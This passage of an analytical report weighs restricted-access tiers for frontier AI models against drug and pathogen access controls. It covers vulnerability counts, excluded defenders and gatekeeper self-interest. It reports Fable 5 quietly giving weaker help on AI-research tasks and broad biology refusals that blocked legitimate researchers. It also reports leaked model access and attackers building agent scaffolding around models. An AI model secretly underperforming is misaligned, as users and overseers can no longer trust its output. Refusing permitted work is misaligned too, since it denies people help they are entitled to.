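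A separate Anthropic study of cyber misuse offers some evidence that the model is only part of what makes an attacker dangerous. The most lasting difference between the highest-risk users and the others was the software they had built around the model, which let it carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. A skilled group could connect the same software to a different model.

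Diversion is a little easier to assess. It happened with Mythos Preview, when members of an online forum got access on launch day, but nobody has published an estimate of how common such leaks are.

### What Glasswing found and what was fixed

Evidence about the head start is better, because both Anthropic and outside researchers have counted flaws and repairs.

By late May 2026, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious (high- or critical-severity) flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. In October, Anthropic reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October (Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, 2026).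 More than 33,000 of these were serious.

The 129,000 figure came from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of those who answered said how many flaws they had fixed. Without that number, we can't tell from the total how much safer the partners became.

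Open-source software has a more detailed public record. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source projects, and they had fixed 75, or 14%. Anthropic said it was early in the usual 90-day period for repairs and that its count probably missed some fixes. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

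The number of fixes did not rise as Anthropic had hoped. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by a researcher at a company that tracks software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the full breakdown:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
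|---|---|
| Found, including candidates nobody has checked | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The 217 fixes are about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which is very low. They are about 0.6% of all the flaws found, but that total includes flaws maintainers hadn't been told about and so couldn't fix.

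The ledger also misses some fixes. In September, VulnCheck found 202 fixes marked in it, while Anthropic claimed 421. The ledger gained only 15 between 8 September and 2 November, and at that rate maintainers would need almost 50 years to clear the list. VulnCheck separately traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the 217 that the ledger marks as fixed. Even if the true number of fixes is several times 217, most of the reported flaws remain open.

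Finding flaws used to be the slow part of this work, but now there are too few people to check and repair them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company's scans had produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. Someone has to confirm that a flaw is real, judge how serious it is, and write and test a patch. Millions of users may then have to install it. AI can write patches too, but these can introduce new flaws, according to The Hacker News.

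Anthropic now lets open-source projects request scans and receive the results before anyone has reviewed them. Maintainers get reports faster but have to check them themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool used by billions of devices, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed a decision. These results look much worse than Anthropic's reported accuracy of 94.2%, although curl is one unusually well-examined project. When Anthropic announced the scanning product in August, it also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help maintainers.

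Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product for businesses used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws. At the time, the product ran on Opus 4.7, a general-tier model. So one of the clearest successes in fixing software didn't depend on the restricted model, which suggests that staff and authority over the code can matter more than access to the strongest model.

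Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. This could mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers never wanted them. Todd reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for flaws in general. He quotes Aviv Nahum, head of the security company Above Security, who says that attackers choose flaws they can reach and profit from. VulnCheck's count also leaves out unpublished flaws, including most of those still waiting for a fix.

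### Was the head start long enough?

Axios reported that organisations outside Glasswing spent about two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview before Anthropic launched Fable 5 with strong safeguards. Those safeguards blocked most cyber work, so attackers gained less from the launch than defenders did, and defenders kept their head start. They lose it for a given flaw when an attacker gets a model without such safeguards that can find and exploit that flaw.

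The head start clearly helped Firefox. Mozilla had the staff to repair 271 flaws and could send the new version directly to its users. The head start has helped much open-source software far less, because maintainers had fixed only a small share of the reported flaws six months later. If equivalent models are six to 12 months behind, some attackers may get access to one before the remaining flaws are fixed.

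Some evidence suggests that others are already finding the same flaws. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover and fix the flaw first. That is good if a defender finds it, but an attacker might find it too.

Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can study the change to find the flaw and exploit it before defenders install the repair. In *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, Schappert (2026) argues that models like Mythos have cut the time defenders have to install a repair from days to hours. She offers no measurements, but the concern is reasonable, and it means that a head start in finding flaws does little for people who install updates slowly.

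Anthropic doesn't claim that Glasswing has done enough. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It also said that critical infrastructure is hard to defend for many reasons that AI can't fix, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026). For example, a water company may know that a pump controller has a flaw but be unable to replace it for years. These admissions are more persuasive than most of Anthropic's claims about its own programme, because the company had an interest in saying the opposite.

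The delay therefore probably helped somewhat, especially large organisations that could repair their own software quickly. Whether it helped as much as Anthropic hoped depends on how many partners fixed the flaws they found, and most haven't disclosed whether they did.

### What data would settle the question

Companies, governments and independent researchers could estimate each number in the formula:

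| Number | What would help to measure it | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| *g*, dependence on the restricted model | Repeating the steps of real attacks with general-tier and restricted models | Governments and independent testers |
| *d*, diversion | Test applications under false identities, and counts of leaked or shared accounts | Companies, with outside auditors |
| *s*, substitution | Monthly tests of open-weight and rival models on the same tasks, and evidence of where banned users go | Independent testers, and companies that share information on misuse |

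Companies would also need to publish totals alongside their case studies. Useful figures would include how many people applied for each tier, how many the company refused, how many it later banned and how long it took to notice them.

The most useful measure of the head start is the share of serious flaws that users no longer face after 30, 90 and 180 days. Counting patches isn't enough, because a patch protects users only once it is installed. Researchers should compare organisations using Mythos with similar ones using a general-tier model such as Opus. Otherwise the restricted tier will get credit for repairs that Opus could have produced.

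A company with more qualified applicants than it can admit could make that comparison much more reliable by choosing among them by lottery. Suppose 400 hospitals and water companies pass the checks and Anthropic can support 200 at first. If it drew the 200 at random and admitted the rest six months later, the two groups would be alike on average. A difference in unrepaired flaws or successful break-ins would then show how much early access helped. Anthropic has already admitted organisations in stages, but it chose the most important ones first, which also had the biggest security teams.

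## Who is shut out, and what does it cost them?

An access tier can exclude people because they can't afford to meet its requirements, because no institution will vouch for them, because they live in the wrong country, or because the gatekeeper has made a mistake. These problems need different remedies. Free credits won't help a researcher in a country the programme doesn't serve, and serving more countries won't help a qualified applicant who fails an identity check because of a software fault.

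People may also go without a drug or technology for reasons that have little to do with access tiers. A clinic may have permission to use a drug but no doctor who knows how to prescribe it. The most direct way to test whether a restriction is the reason is to lift it and see what changes, as the United States has recently done with two medicines.

### Clozapine

Clozapine is the only approved medicine for schizophrenia that hasn't responded to other drugs, but it can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells that can be fatal. Its REMS therefore required doctors, pharmacies and patients to enrol, and pharmacists to check the patient's enrolment and blood tests before dispensing it.

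The FDA ended the programme on 13 June 2025. The FDA (2025) explained that doctors now understand the risk better than when it approved clozapine in 1989, and that a warning on the label is enough to keep the benefits greater than the risks. Patients and carers had also told its advisers that the programme sometimes stopped people from getting the drug. The FDA still recommends regular blood tests, but nobody has to report the results before a patient can collect the next supply.

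Few of the Americans who might benefit from clozapine take it. In *Global trends in clozapine utilisation between 2014 and 2024*, Fitzgerald, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 0.2% of a population should be taking the drug at any time. They used prescription and sales records from 75 countries to estimate the share who were. In the United States, that share fell from 0.045% in 2014 to 0.029% in 2024, about a seventh of the 0.2% target. Only New Zealand and Finland exceeded it.

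The same study gives reasons to doubt that the REMS was the main cause. In the 60 countries with enough data, stricter blood-testing rules weren't associated with lower use once the researchers accounted for the number of psychiatrists. Each extra psychiatrist per 100,000 people was associated with about 12% more use. Many doctors avoid clozapine because they have little experience prescribing it or worry about its other side effects.

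Clozapine use also varies widely within the United States, where every state had the same REMS. In 2019, use in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, differed 13-fold between states, according to *Declines and pronounced state-level variation in clozapine use among Medicare patients*. North and South Dakota, both thinly populated, were among the highest prescribers. Doctors had also turned from clozapine to newer antipsychotics. *Clozapine*, a review of guidelines and prescribing, reports that its share of prescriptions for second-generation antipsychotics fell from 11% in 1999 to less than 5% in 2002.

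The REMS could still have made things worse. Fitzgerald and colleagues measured how strict the blood-testing rules were but not how much paperwork came with them, and their data stop before the FDA ended the programme. Prescribing figures for the years after June 2025 should show more clearly whether it did.

Some healthy people, particularly those of African descent, naturally have fewer of the white blood cells counted in the tests for clozapine access. A single threshold could produce a false refusal, denying them the drug when they were in no unusual danger. The FDA later set separate thresholds for them.

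### The buprenorphine waiver

Buprenorphine is an opioid that prevents fatal overdoses and helps people stop using drugs such as heroin and fentanyl. Until January 2023, American doctors could prescribe oxycodone with an ordinary DEA registration but needed an "X-waiver" as well to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction. Shortly before the waiver ended, only 6% of physicians and 9% of nurse practitioners had one, according to *Changes in Buprenorphine Prescribing in Community Health Centers*.

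The patients who got treatment were overwhelmingly white. Between 2012 and 2015, white patients made 12.7 million visits that led to a buprenorphine prescription, compared with 363,000 by patients of other races, according to the American Medical Association's *Black patients less likely to get treatment for opioid-use disorder*. Rates of opioid addiction were similar among Black and white Americans. The larger white population explains part of this 35-to-one ratio, but it can't explain all of it.

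Treatment was also concentrated among people who had private insurance or paid for it themselves. The waiver may have contributed to this, because when few doctors can prescribe a drug, they can choose the patients who pay best. If so, a rule about doctors' training excluded poorer patients.

Removing the waiver let many more doctors prescribe the medication, but few additional patients received it. By December 2023 there were 53,600 prescribers, 27% more than a year earlier, while the number of people filling prescriptions had risen only about 2%, to around 845,000 (Associated Press, 2024). According to the University of Michigan's *It’s easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication*, 48,200 people started treatment that month, up from 46,500 in December 2022.

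An earlier relaxation had similar results. During the pandemic, the government let doctors get a waiver to prescribe buprenorphine to up to 30 patients without the usual eight hours of training. Researchers studied communities in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio, and found that the number of patients rose only in Massachusetts, by 1.7% (*Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements*).

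Insurance seems to have mattered more. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *More Reforms Needed to Boost Buprenorphine Uptake* (2025) describes research showing that, between 2018 and 2024, prescribing rose by 27.3% in states that expanded Medicaid during that period and fell by 2.1% in states that never did. Some states also stopped nurses from prescribing buprenorphine or made doctors get an insurer's approval first.

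Changes in Medicaid enrollment also complicate the before-and-after comparison. Around the time the waiver ended, states resumed the Medicaid eligibility checks they had suspended during the pandemic. Some patients probably lost their insurance just as more doctors became able to treat them, so the totals may understate how much the repeal helped.

Doctors responded better to free consultations and training on buprenorphine, which a University of Michigan project introduced in the state's 83 counties at different times. The numbers of prescribers and patients both rose sharply soon after the project reached a county, but not in counties still waiting for it. The staggered start makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison.

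The waiver may still have done lasting harm. For about 20 years it gave most doctors a reason not to learn how to treat addiction, and they couldn't make up for that lost experience as soon as it was abolished.

### Morphine in poor countries

Morphine is cheap and effective for severe pain, but most of the world's patients can't get it. Between 2010 and 2013, countries received 298.5 tonnes of morphine and equivalent opioids each year, of which 0.1 tonnes, or about 0.03%, went to low-income countries, according to *Alleviating the access abyss in palliative care and pain relief* (Knaul, Farmer and colleagues, 2017), the report of a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet.

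| Country | Opioids per patient needing palliative care, per year (as morphine) | Share of estimated need met |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 55,704 mg | 3,150% |
| Mexico | 562 mg | 36% |
| India | 43 mg | 4% |
| Haiti | 5.3 mg | 0.8% |
| Nigeria | 0.8 mg | 0.2% |

Low- and middle-income countries use about 4,750 kg of morphine a year for palliative care, according to IDPC's *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025). Bringing every region up to a minimally adequate level would take at least 43,000 kg. The world makes enough morphine for this, but manufacturers turn more than 200,000 kg of it into codeine. At the current pace, poorly supplied countries would need around 230 years to reach even half the level of rich ones, according to Belgium's Institute of Tropical Medicine (2026).

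Knaul and colleagues estimated that closing the gap would cost about $145 million a year if every country paid the lowest prices that some rich countries pay. At actual prices, it would cost about four times as much. Companies have little reason to compete for these customers, because morphine brings low profits and a high risk of liability (*Towards opioid access without excess*).

Under an international drug-control treaty, each country estimates how much morphine it will need and reports its consumption to the International Narcotics Control Board (Clark, Crowther and colleagues, 2022, *Calculating worldwide needs for morphine for pain in advanced cancer*). If doctors rarely prescribe morphine, the government may underestimate the need and import too little for its patients.

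National rules can be stricter still. *Perceptions of Barriers to Using Opioid Analgesics* reports that some African countries let only doctors prescribe opioids, which excludes patients whose nearest clinic has only nurses. Prescribers also fear making mistakes. In a World Health Organization survey covering 105 countries, more than a third of respondents mentioned legal or regulatory barriers, and those in poorer countries often blamed irregular supplies caused by a lack of money (PAHO's *People with medical needs are “left behind in pain” reveals new report*).

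Shortages can be avoided under the treaty. Palliative care clinics in the Indian state of Kerala no longer run out of morphine, while patients in most of India have almost no access to it. Local production alone isn't enough. Uganda makes its own oral morphine but meets only 2% to 11% of the need, depending on the estimate. The controls probably cause a substantial part of the shortage, especially by frightening doctors, but relaxing them wouldn't pay for medicine or train anyone to use it.

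### Research on dangerous pathogens

American scientists had a different complaint after Congress tightened access to dangerous pathogens in 2001 and 2002. They could still do the research, but it became slower and more expensive. In 2010 Dias and colleagues compared the number of papers published with the amount of US research funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the new rules didn't cover.

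| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 35% |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on the restricted pathogens had become two to five times as expensive, but research on the control had become more expensive too. If anthrax research had followed the control's trend, it would have produced about 11 papers per $1 million. The average anthrax paper actually cost about 3.7 times what it would have at that rate. For Ebola, the equivalent figure is about 1.5 times.

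The rules may not explain all of this extra cost. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, points out that the study didn't account for the kind of research, and that animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive. Morse has some interest in defending the rules, because he works at the CDC, which enforces them, and he helped design the original ones. But his objection is a good one. Funding for these pathogens grew rapidly after the anthrax letters, and new laboratories can spend a lot of money before they publish anything.

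The total number of papers rose, and the work didn't become concentrated in a few "gatekeeper institutions", according to CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010). New scientists joined the field, though many soon left. So the rules don't seem to have given large institutions a monopoly, though that was a reasonable fear. Scientists mostly accepted the restrictions. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens. In an earlier survey, about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades.

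Wilkie reported in *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* that the CDC's clearance rules had halted the work of John Galgiani, a microbiologist in Tucson who wanted to know why Valley fever had become an epidemic in southern Arizona. The fungus that causes the disease lives in the local soil, so the rules stopped him from studying something people nearby were already breathing in. The government later took the fungus off the select-agent list.

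Such corrections can be slow. *Trimming tiers*, an analysis of the pathogen rules, found no published criteria for taking an agent off the list or out of Tier 1. The government has changed Tier 1 only twice since creating it, both times to add to it.

### Waiting for Mythos

AI companies' access programmes are too new to have a record like this, but they have already drawn some of the same complaints. Small organisations couldn't apply to join Project Glasswing, and Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* pointed out that an online forum had access to Mythos while an important public agency was still waiting.

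That agency was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, although the National Security Agency was using it. By mid-June CISA had full access but no clear White House rules for using it, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

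It is unclear whether Anthropic's selection caused the delay. The company had briefed CISA on what the model could do. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, and the White House was negotiating access for civilian agencies. As with buprenorphine, permission alone was not enough, because the agency also needed people and instructions.

The public complaints also give a poor picture of who was missing out, because CISA has sources who talk to journalists, while a rural clinic that never heard of Glasswing or a volunteer who gave up halfway through an application form does not.

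### Living in the wrong country

Security researchers in regions that Daybreak doesn't cover can't apply. Biologists abroad had a similar problem with GPT‑Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI first offered to selected enterprise customers. The first customers named in Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* were Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, all American.

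OpenAI's stated criteria for access to GPT‑Rosalind covered health benefits, legitimate research and strong security. A hospital laboratory in Ghana could meet the first two but be refused for weak security because it could not afford the security staff that a drug company employs.

Governments can also keep out organisations that a company has already approved. The technology news site DIGIT reported that when some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic was still trying to restore it for its international partners. Better vetting by Anthropic wouldn't have shortened the partners' wait.

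A block on a whole country is easy to enforce and may stop some dangerous users, but most of the people it stops are probably harmless. The civilian scientists Anthropic found in blocked countries could use Claude only by evading the block, so colleagues who obeyed the rules had no access to it.

### Biology on Fable 5

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company says it did this because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. It expected many false refusals, but the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it developed a more precise classifier.

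Scientists quickly objected. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the model for turning away people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Researchers were also angry that Anthropic would sometimes switch users to a weaker model without telling them, a plan it quickly dropped. Anthropic had made matters worse at launch by promoting its new technology as a way to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, because ordinary Fable customers couldn't use it for that work.

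Other users complained that harmless questions set off the safeguards and sometimes stopped a session mid-task. One joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made" (The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*).

Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. To make it, Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train the classifier on what to block, asked outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. The update most helped people with questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Professional biology stayed blocked. Anthropic also kept a safety margin, which blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

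The 85% is an average, and the people with the strongest professional reason to use the model gained the least. Suppose, for example, that a student and a virologist each ran into ten fallbacks a week before the update. If the student now runs into none and the virologist still runs into ten, the total has halved but the virologist is no better off.

In this case the tier clearly caused the gap, because a virologist with a paid account, a laboratory and years of experience lacked only Anthropic's permission. The loss is harder to judge. Blocked questions went to Opus, which could still answer many of them, so the virologist lost the difference between the two models, and nobody has measured how much research that delayed.

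The risk of an epidemic is a fairly convincing reason to accept that many legitimate requests will be refused, but it justifies blocking anonymous users better than it justifies making known scientists wait. Even a drug company with inspected laboratories had no general way to apply for access when Fable 5 launched.

### What the companies offer instead

Both companies have tried to help some of the people they shut out.

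| Complaint | What the companies offer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Anthropic's credits for research projects and open-source security | Credits don't pay anyone to repair flaws |
| No institution | Defense Access and Daybreak Blue for individuals | Advanced offensive work, and OpenAI's programme for dual-use biology, require an organisation |
| Country | More international partners in Glasswing | A good application can't overcome a regional block |
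| Mistaken refusal | More precise classifiers, and the chance to reapply | OpenAI's support staff can't explain or overturn a failed identity check |

Anthropic's academic plan mainly gives financial help. Once Anthropic has verified the head of a laboratory, that person can add the laboratory's other researchers. A scientist without a laboratory can't use this route, but Anthropic says any researcher can apply for the separate project credits.

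Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source software offers credits to organisations that patch important projects, automate repairs or make software resistant to whole classes of attack. It is starting with a few large grants, so a volunteer who maintains one small program will probably benefit only if a bigger organisation chooses to help them. The credits are also worth less to a maintainer than the same amount in cash, because overloaded volunteers need time more than another scan. Anthropic's earlier $4 million in direct donations to open-source security groups, made through Glasswing, could pay for staff.

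Providing finished scan results is a promising way to help organisations with few experts, because their staff don't need to know how to direct Mythos. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already use, which could reach organisations that would never apply to an AI company for access.

Anthropic's scanning product examines only code the customer owns. It is of little use to independent bug hunters, who look for flaws in other people's products. A small water company may have the same difficulty, because it buys its pump controllers and never sees their code. It has to wait for the manufacturer to scan the code and send out a fix.

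Someone still has to install that repair. The Michigan buprenorphine project succeeded because it gave doctors practical help as well as permission, and small organisations probably need the same from AI companies or governments. Sending an engineer to 50 water companies a year might protect more people than approving another 50 accounts.

### Who bears the harm

When attackers break into a hospital that an AI company has turned away, the hospital pays to repair its systems. Its patients may lose their privacy or miss an operation, and nearby hospitals may have to take in emergencies. The people affected had no say in the AI company's decision, and most will never know about it.

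Suppose, with invented figures, that a company refuses access to 1,000 small hospitals, and that access would have cut each one's yearly risk of a serious break-in from 5% to 4%. The refusals would lead to about ten extra break-ins a year. If each hospital serves 20,000 people, the harm could reach 200,000 patients. The real benefit of access could be close to zero for hospitals with nobody to fix the flaws the AI finds. But even a small benefit per hospital adds up when a company refuses many of them.

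The AI company would probably never see this harm. If it approved a hospital and a thief used the hospital's account to attack someone, the company's logs would record the attack, and journalists could name the model. If it refused the hospital, nobody could tell which of the 50 break-ins access would have prevented. The company therefore has a stronger reason to avoid false approvals than false refusals, even when the refusals do more harm. Drug regulators face similar pressure, because safety databases record patients who die from clozapine but not patients who never received it.

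Excluded defenders get some protection from those with access. A hospital that uses Firefox benefits from Mozilla's use of Mythos to find flaws in the browser, even if nobody there has used the model. But it gets no such help with an appointment system that a local firm wrote for it, because no approved organisation has a reason to examine that code.

Restricting access can also harm organisations that do have it. Many companies rely on CISA for warnings about new threats, so delaying CISA's access could leave them less well informed. A bank that has scanned all its own software with Mythos can still lose its customers' details if attackers break into the small firm that prints its statements.

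## Can those who control access abuse that power?

A gatekeeper can abuse its control over access by blocking competitors or otherwise serving its own interests. A government can also use this control to reward friends and punish critics. Any of these abuses can look like a safety decision. For example, a company that refuses to sell a dangerous drug to a rival may be protecting patients, its profits or both, but it would probably cite patient safety whatever its motive.

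### Drug makers and their generic rivals

To sell a generic drug, a company must show that the drug delivers the same amount of active ingredient to the body, at about the same rate, as the brand-name version. The company usually gives both versions to volunteers and compares the levels of the drug in their blood. The tests require 1,500 to 5,000 units of the brand-name drug, according to *FDA Begins Naming Firms Accused of Stalling Generic Competitors*, a news report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

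A generic maker can normally buy samples of a brand-name drug from a wholesaler. But some REMS programmes let only certified pharmacies stock a drug and only enrolled patients receive it. The generic maker then has to ask the brand-name manufacturer, which will lose sales if the generic succeeds. Some manufacturers refused, citing the safety rules. Without samples, a generic maker can't complete its application, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017) explains. The report also gives the opposing argument that the FDA restricts distribution only for drugs that would otherwise be too dangerous to sell.

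The law also generally required generic makers to share a single REMS with the brand-name company, and that company could delay them by dragging out the negotiations.

According to *Say My Name, Say My Name*, an article by the law firm AGG, the law already prohibited companies from using REMS conditions to block or delay generics. But the FDA couldn't force a company to sell samples to a generic maker. It could review the generic maker's plan for handling the samples and confirm that a sale wouldn't break the safety rules, and it could refer suspected anticompetitive conduct to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2018 it began naming companies that might be withholding samples. The generic maker's main remedy was an antitrust lawsuit, which was expensive and hard to win.

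The best-known of these lawsuits involved thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in the 1950s and 1960s. Celgene later sold it as Thalomid and sold a related cancer drug, Revlimid, both under strict distribution programmes. The generic maker Mylan spent years asking for samples of both drugs, and sued Celgene in 2014. Celgene argued that it was protecting patients and that a company has no general duty to help its competitors. The FTC told the court that refusing to supply samples could break antitrust law in some circumstances.

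Celgene paid Mylan $62 million to settle in 2019, so no court finally decided whether it had broken the law. That was less than three days' sales of Revlimid, which had brought in about $9.7 billion the year before. Patents also protected Revlimid, and the first American generic arrived only in 2022, so Celgene's refusal to supply samples can't explain the whole delay. Still, the case shows how much a company can gain from a real danger. Nobody disputed that thalidomide needed strict controls, which made it hard to tell a cautious refusal from a self-interested one.

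In December 2019 Congress passed the CREATES Act, which gave generic makers a specific right to sue for samples. If the drug's REMS restricts its distribution, the generic maker must ask the FDA to authorise the purchase, and the FDA checks that the generic maker can test the drug safely. The brand-name company must then supply enough of the drug on fair terms. The U.S. Code's *Actions for delays of generic drugs and biosimilar biological products* defines fair terms as a price no higher than the wholesale price, prompt delivery and no extra conditions.

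A court can order a company to hand over the samples and pay the other side's legal costs. If the company had no legitimate reason to refuse, the court can also make it pay damages of up to the revenue it earned from the drug during the delay. Waiting could now cost a company like Celgene more than it earns from the delay. The Act also protects the brand-name company from liability if the generic maker handles the samples carelessly, and makes it easier for the FDA to let a generic maker run its own safety programme.

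By spring 2024 the FDA had issued 60 authorisations and denied only two requests, according to the Pink Sheet's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*. So generic makers could nearly always satisfy the FDA that they would handle the drugs safely. This weakens the safety argument for earlier refusals, though it doesn't prove that those refusals were dishonest. In the first lawsuit under the Act, Teva dropped its case after Amicus Therapeutics agreed to supply samples of Galafold, a medicine for a rare inherited disease.

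Brand-name companies also have a complaint. An article in LSIPR, a life-science patent publication, argues that the Act lets generic makers decide how much they need, so a generic maker could keep demanding excessive amounts at wholesale prices.

### The only legal cannabis farm

From 1968 until 2021, researchers in the United States could legally get domestically grown cannabis from only one place, a farm at the University of Mississippi. The university grew it under a contract with the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), and the DEA, which licenses growers, approved no one else.

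Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied for a licence to grow cannabis for research in 2001. An administrative judge at the DEA recommended approving him in 2007, but the agency refused in 2009, saying that the existing supply was adequate and that an international drug treaty required tight government control of cultivation. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013.

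Scientists complained that the university's cannabis was weaker and less varied than what patients were buying from dispensaries. The arrangement also obstructed drug development. A company seeking FDA approval normally has to run its final trials on the product it plans to sell, but the university grew cannabis for research, not commercial sale.

Neither agency profited from the monopoly the way Celgene could profit from withholding samples. But NIDA exists to study drug abuse, and it said in 2010 that it generally didn't fund research into the possible medical benefits of cannabis. The DEA's main job is to stop illegal drugs. A single secure farm was convenient for both agencies, and neither was responsible for developing new medicines. Even an honest gatekeeper can therefore hold back useful work if its mission gives it no reason to value that work.

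The DEA announced in 2016 that it would license more growers, then took another five years to start approving them. In 2018, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the arrangement with Mississippi did not fully comply with the treaty the DEA had cited to keep other growers out.

### Choosing cybersecurity's winners

Security companies now have a similar worry about Anthropic and OpenAI, which Axios has called cybersecurity's "kingmakers". A security firm with access to Mythos might find flaws that its competitors can't and build products they can't match. If so, Anthropic's choice to approve one firm and refuse another could determine which of them wins customers.

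Anthropic has commercial interests in these access decisions. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, a member of Glasswing's original group, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic also sells its own scanning product while deciding which other security companies can build products on Mythos.

None of this shows that Anthropic chose unfairly. Amazon runs much of the world's cloud computing, so almost any sensible list of important defenders would include it. Anthropic's rule against products that let customers write their own prompts limits its competitors, but its own scanner doesn't let customers write prompts for Mythos either. Anthropic has also made favouritism harder by publishing detailed evidence lists for Red Team Access, because a firm that meets them but is refused can reasonably ask why. OpenAI leaves itself more room for judgement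 by considering how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity as a whole.

Nor has anyone shown that access to Mythos affects which security firms win contracts.

Anthropic initially required Glasswing members to keep what Mythos found confidential. Under those terms, a bank that discovered a flaw in its software couldn't freely warn a thousand smaller banks using the same software. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

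Anthropic changed the terms within two months of launching Glasswing. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, members can now share findings with other companies, government agencies, software maintainers, journalists and the public if they disclose them responsibly. Anthropic said members had asked for the original protections early in the programme.

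That explanation is plausible, because no company wants others to discuss a security flaw in its systems before the flaw is fixed. But the members' interests differed from the public's. Intentionally or not, the terms protected the large companies in the programme and left smaller companies outside it less informed.

### Hidden limits on AI research

The clearest case of an AI company limiting potential competitors came with the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, that Fable would give deliberately weaker help with some work on developing advanced AI models, such as building the systems used to train them. Fable would still answer these requests, but users would not be told that the help was weaker. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude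 Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

A hidden limit can do more damage than a refusal, because an engineer who unknowingly gets poor code may conclude that a good idea doesn't work and abandon it. After a refusal, the engineer can use another model or do the work alone.

Researchers objected within hours. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies.

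Anthropic apologised the next day for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers whose software called the model directly would get a reason for the refusal. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it had hidden the limits because users can test a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests.

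This explains the secrecy but not the restriction itself, which Anthropic kept. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic cited national security and its terms of service, which forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. It described this as a standard industry rule.

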